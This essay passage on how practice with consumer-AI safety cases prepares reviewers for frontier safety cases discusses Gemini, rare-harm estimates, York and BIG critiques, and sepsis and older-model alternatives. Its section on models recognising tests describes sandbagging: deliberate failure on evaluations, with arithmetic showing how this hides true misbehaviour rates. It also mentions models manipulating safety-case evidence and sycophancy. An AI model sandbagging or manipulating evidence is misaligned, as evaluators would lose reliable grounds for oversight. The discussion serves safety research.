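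Independent reviewers are scarce. Anthropic requires an outside review if a risk report both covers models past its threshold for automated research and redacts information that a reader would need to judge the risk. It asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. Reviewing the Gemini case without private evidence took about four person-months, so doing as much work in 30 days would take about four people working full-time. Anthropic acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such reviews. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that Google DeepMind's policy "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

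Consumer safety cases could help to train more reviewers, who would learn to notice vague claims and missing links in an argument. These flaws made up much of what the Gemini team found. But reviewing a case for a playlist recommender would give them no experience of how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, including when a model fakes good behaviour, and Anthropic particularly wants people who know this.

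### Harms too rare to learn from

By the rule of three, 22 minutes of traffic is enough to support the video app's limit. RobotCorp can't gather comparable evidence. If its target means a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm in each three-month period the case covers, confirming it from experience would take 30,000 periods without harm, or 7,500 years at one company.

A developer can instead break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Suppose that 100 people a year seriously seek a model's help with a weapon, that its safeguards fail for 1 in 1,000 of them, and that 1 in 100 of those people then causes a catastrophe. The expected rate is

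100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year

Practice with consumer products would help with the middle figure, which the developer can estimate by attacking its own safeguards many times, much as the video app's company measures its classifier. The other two figures, the number of people who try and the share who succeed, are mostly guesses. If each could be ten times higher or lower, the true rate could be anywhere from one catastrophe in 10 years to one in 100,000 years. Google DeepMind says in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of severe harm are "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", and it uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention.

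Some habits from consumer products could be dangerous at the frontier. A team that can restore last week's model within a day has good reason to release an update, watch what happens and fix any problems. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update shows the appeal of this approach. But a developer can't recall a model after someone has stolen its weights, and rolling back an update doesn't undo a catastrophe it has already caused. People who move from consumer products to frontier safety cases would have to learn not to rely on fixing problems after release.

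### Models that recognise a test

An inability argument treats failure on a test as a sign that the model lacks an ability. A model can also fail because the tasks were too narrow, because testers gave it fewer tools than users will, or because it recognised the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers of the Gemini case objected that it didn't prove sandbagging hadn't occurred.

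Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90 percent of tests. The measured rate will be

0.1 × 1 percent = 0.1 percent

or a tenth of the true one. A million more tests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The video app's faulty classifier caused a similar error, but people could correct it by labelling a sample of videos by hand. No comparable sample shows what a model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

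Google DeepMind's case is especially vulnerable to this problem because one of the abilities it tests for is a model's awareness of its own situation. A model with enough of that awareness might recognise the test and fail deliberately, so testers can't tell from the result alone whether a model lacks the ability or is concealing it. If the ability develops gradually, a model that is just acquiring it would probably conceal it badly, and testers might notice if they tested often enough.

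Consumer chatbots offer some relevant practice because many run on frontier models. A team could learn OpenAI's method of replaying users' conversations, which models rarely identify as tests, and use it in a frontier safety case. However, the method only shows behavior that ordinary requests elicit, and very few users ask for help with a weapon.

Advanced models may also help to produce the safety case. Anthropic expects that models past its threshold for automated research might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and wants that analysis to account for the possibility that the models manipulated the evidence. Barrett and colleagues worry about documents that look coherent but that nobody responsible understands. They propose that decision-makers show their understanding, for example by defending the case without AI assistance or finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.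 They designed such exercises for RobotCorp but haven't tried them on anyone. A consumer product would be a good place to start, because little is at risk if a manager fails the exercise.

### What York's engineers think frontier cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticize frontier safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They contrast this with aviation, where the argument that an aircraft is safe rests on careful engineering decisions throughout its development, as well as on test flights without a crash. A frontier developer could similarly describe how it removed information about weapons from the training data, or why it decided against a design that would hide the model's reasoning. A case that starts with the finished model has little room for such decisions.

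Their second complaint is that frontier safety cases neglect hazard analysis. Researchers often begin with a catastrophe and consider only dangers large enough to cause it. For this reason, some frontier definitions of harm exclude sycophancy, although it can hurt people. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could do billions of dollars of damage.

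If these criticisms are right, the sixth premise looks stronger, because consumer teams would be practising what frontier teams neglect. They could keep a hazard log from the first design onwards and study harms that happen often enough to investigate. The review of the Gemini case supports York's engineers on this point, arguing that tests of a product can't justify deployment without evidence about the organisation and its processes. Feakins and colleagues also disagree with AISI researchers, whom they read as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. York's engineers think culture matters more as models become more capable.

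Frontier developers have answered some of this criticism. Google DeepMind says it manages risk throughout a model's development, and Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work. York's own example is also far from finished. It covers only two of many possible hazards (deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction), and its evidence comes from published research instead of one developer's records.

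The principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is another weak point. Feakins and colleagues note that if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite. They suggest using ALARP to avoid this problem. But ALARP weighs cost against benefit, and no finite cost is too high to reduce an infinite harm. The developer would still have to give the catastrophe a finite value, which it had hoped to avoid.

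### One case for everyday and catastrophic harms

Habli and colleagues want to cover both kinds of harm in one safety case, which they call the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears its risks and whether that is fair. The next level is an argument about the whole system in its setting, which relies on arguments about the models inside it. Those models may be built for one purpose, like the video app's classifier, or general-purpose, like Gemini. Dangerous capabilities belong in the argument about a general-purpose model, because they are a concern wherever anyone uses it.

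Joining the two cases can reveal conflicts that developers would miss if they wrote them separately. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings partly to prevent harmful answers, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the same training can make a chatbot more sycophantic. The training would count as a safeguard in a case about weapons and as a hazard in a case about vulnerable users. In a single case, the developer would have to justify accepting more sycophancy in return for fewer harmful answers.

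A combined case could also bury catastrophic hazards among trivial ones, as some military safety cases did, and a chatbot has many trivial hazards. Separate modules would reduce this danger if reviewers could read the module on catastrophic capabilities by itself.

So far the BIG argument is mainly a structure. The paper illustrates parts of it with real projects and says the field urgently needs case studies of actual AI systems. The leading developers still handle frontier safety separately from other AI risks. Anthropic restricts its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with others elsewhere, and Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to its other safety practices. A consumer team's work would therefore not fit directly into either company's frontier safety case today.

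### Two other places to practise

Machine learning in cars and hospitals is one alternative. Its safety cases already deal with serious injury and death, and its engineers know how to turn a hazard into a requirement. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose of one of these drugs can be dangerous. The model recommended such a change in 35 percent of cases, while clinicians made one in 3 percent of the same cases. The researchers added a penalty for sudden changes, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, which reduced the model's figure to 8 percent.

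Here a hazard analysis led to a measurable change in the model, which most of the consumer examples don't demonstrate. The test used past cases, so it doesn't establish that patients would have done better. The 8 percent rate is also still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

The drawback of practicing on consumer systems is that mistakes can injure or kill people. An Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise suspended its robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023 after a series of pedestrian injuries. People learn from such events, but nobody should plan to rely on them for learning. Working on a sepsis model also teaches little about a general-purpose model, because the sepsis model has one known purpose, while nobody fully knows what the general-purpose model can do.

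The other alternative is to practise on current frontier models. A team that reviews one has to deal with dangerous abilities, sandbagging and undefined catastrophes, and the Gemini review shows that outsiders can do useful work from public documents. The team can choose an older model so that a mistake does no harm. AISI's warning that experience with less capable models isn't enough still applies. Someone who becomes expert in inability arguments may soon need to write control arguments instead.

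Practice of this kind also takes a lot of time and gives little feedback. The Gemini review took six people about 13 days each, or 78 workdays. At the ten workdays assumed earlier for a careful consumer safety case, the same time would be enough for seven, and use of those products would show fairly soon whether some of the claims were wrong. The Gemini reviewers may never learn whether the model could have caused severe harm. They also worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing their safety cases, which would leave fewer to practise on.

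An older frontier model is probably the better exercise for staff at a frontier developer, because they can see the private evidence and will face the same kinds of doubt in their own work. Consumer products make more sense for people without that access, including many of the reviewers developers will need. Those reviewers would still have to learn about sandbagging and dangerous capabilities before anyone relied on their judgement of a frontier case.
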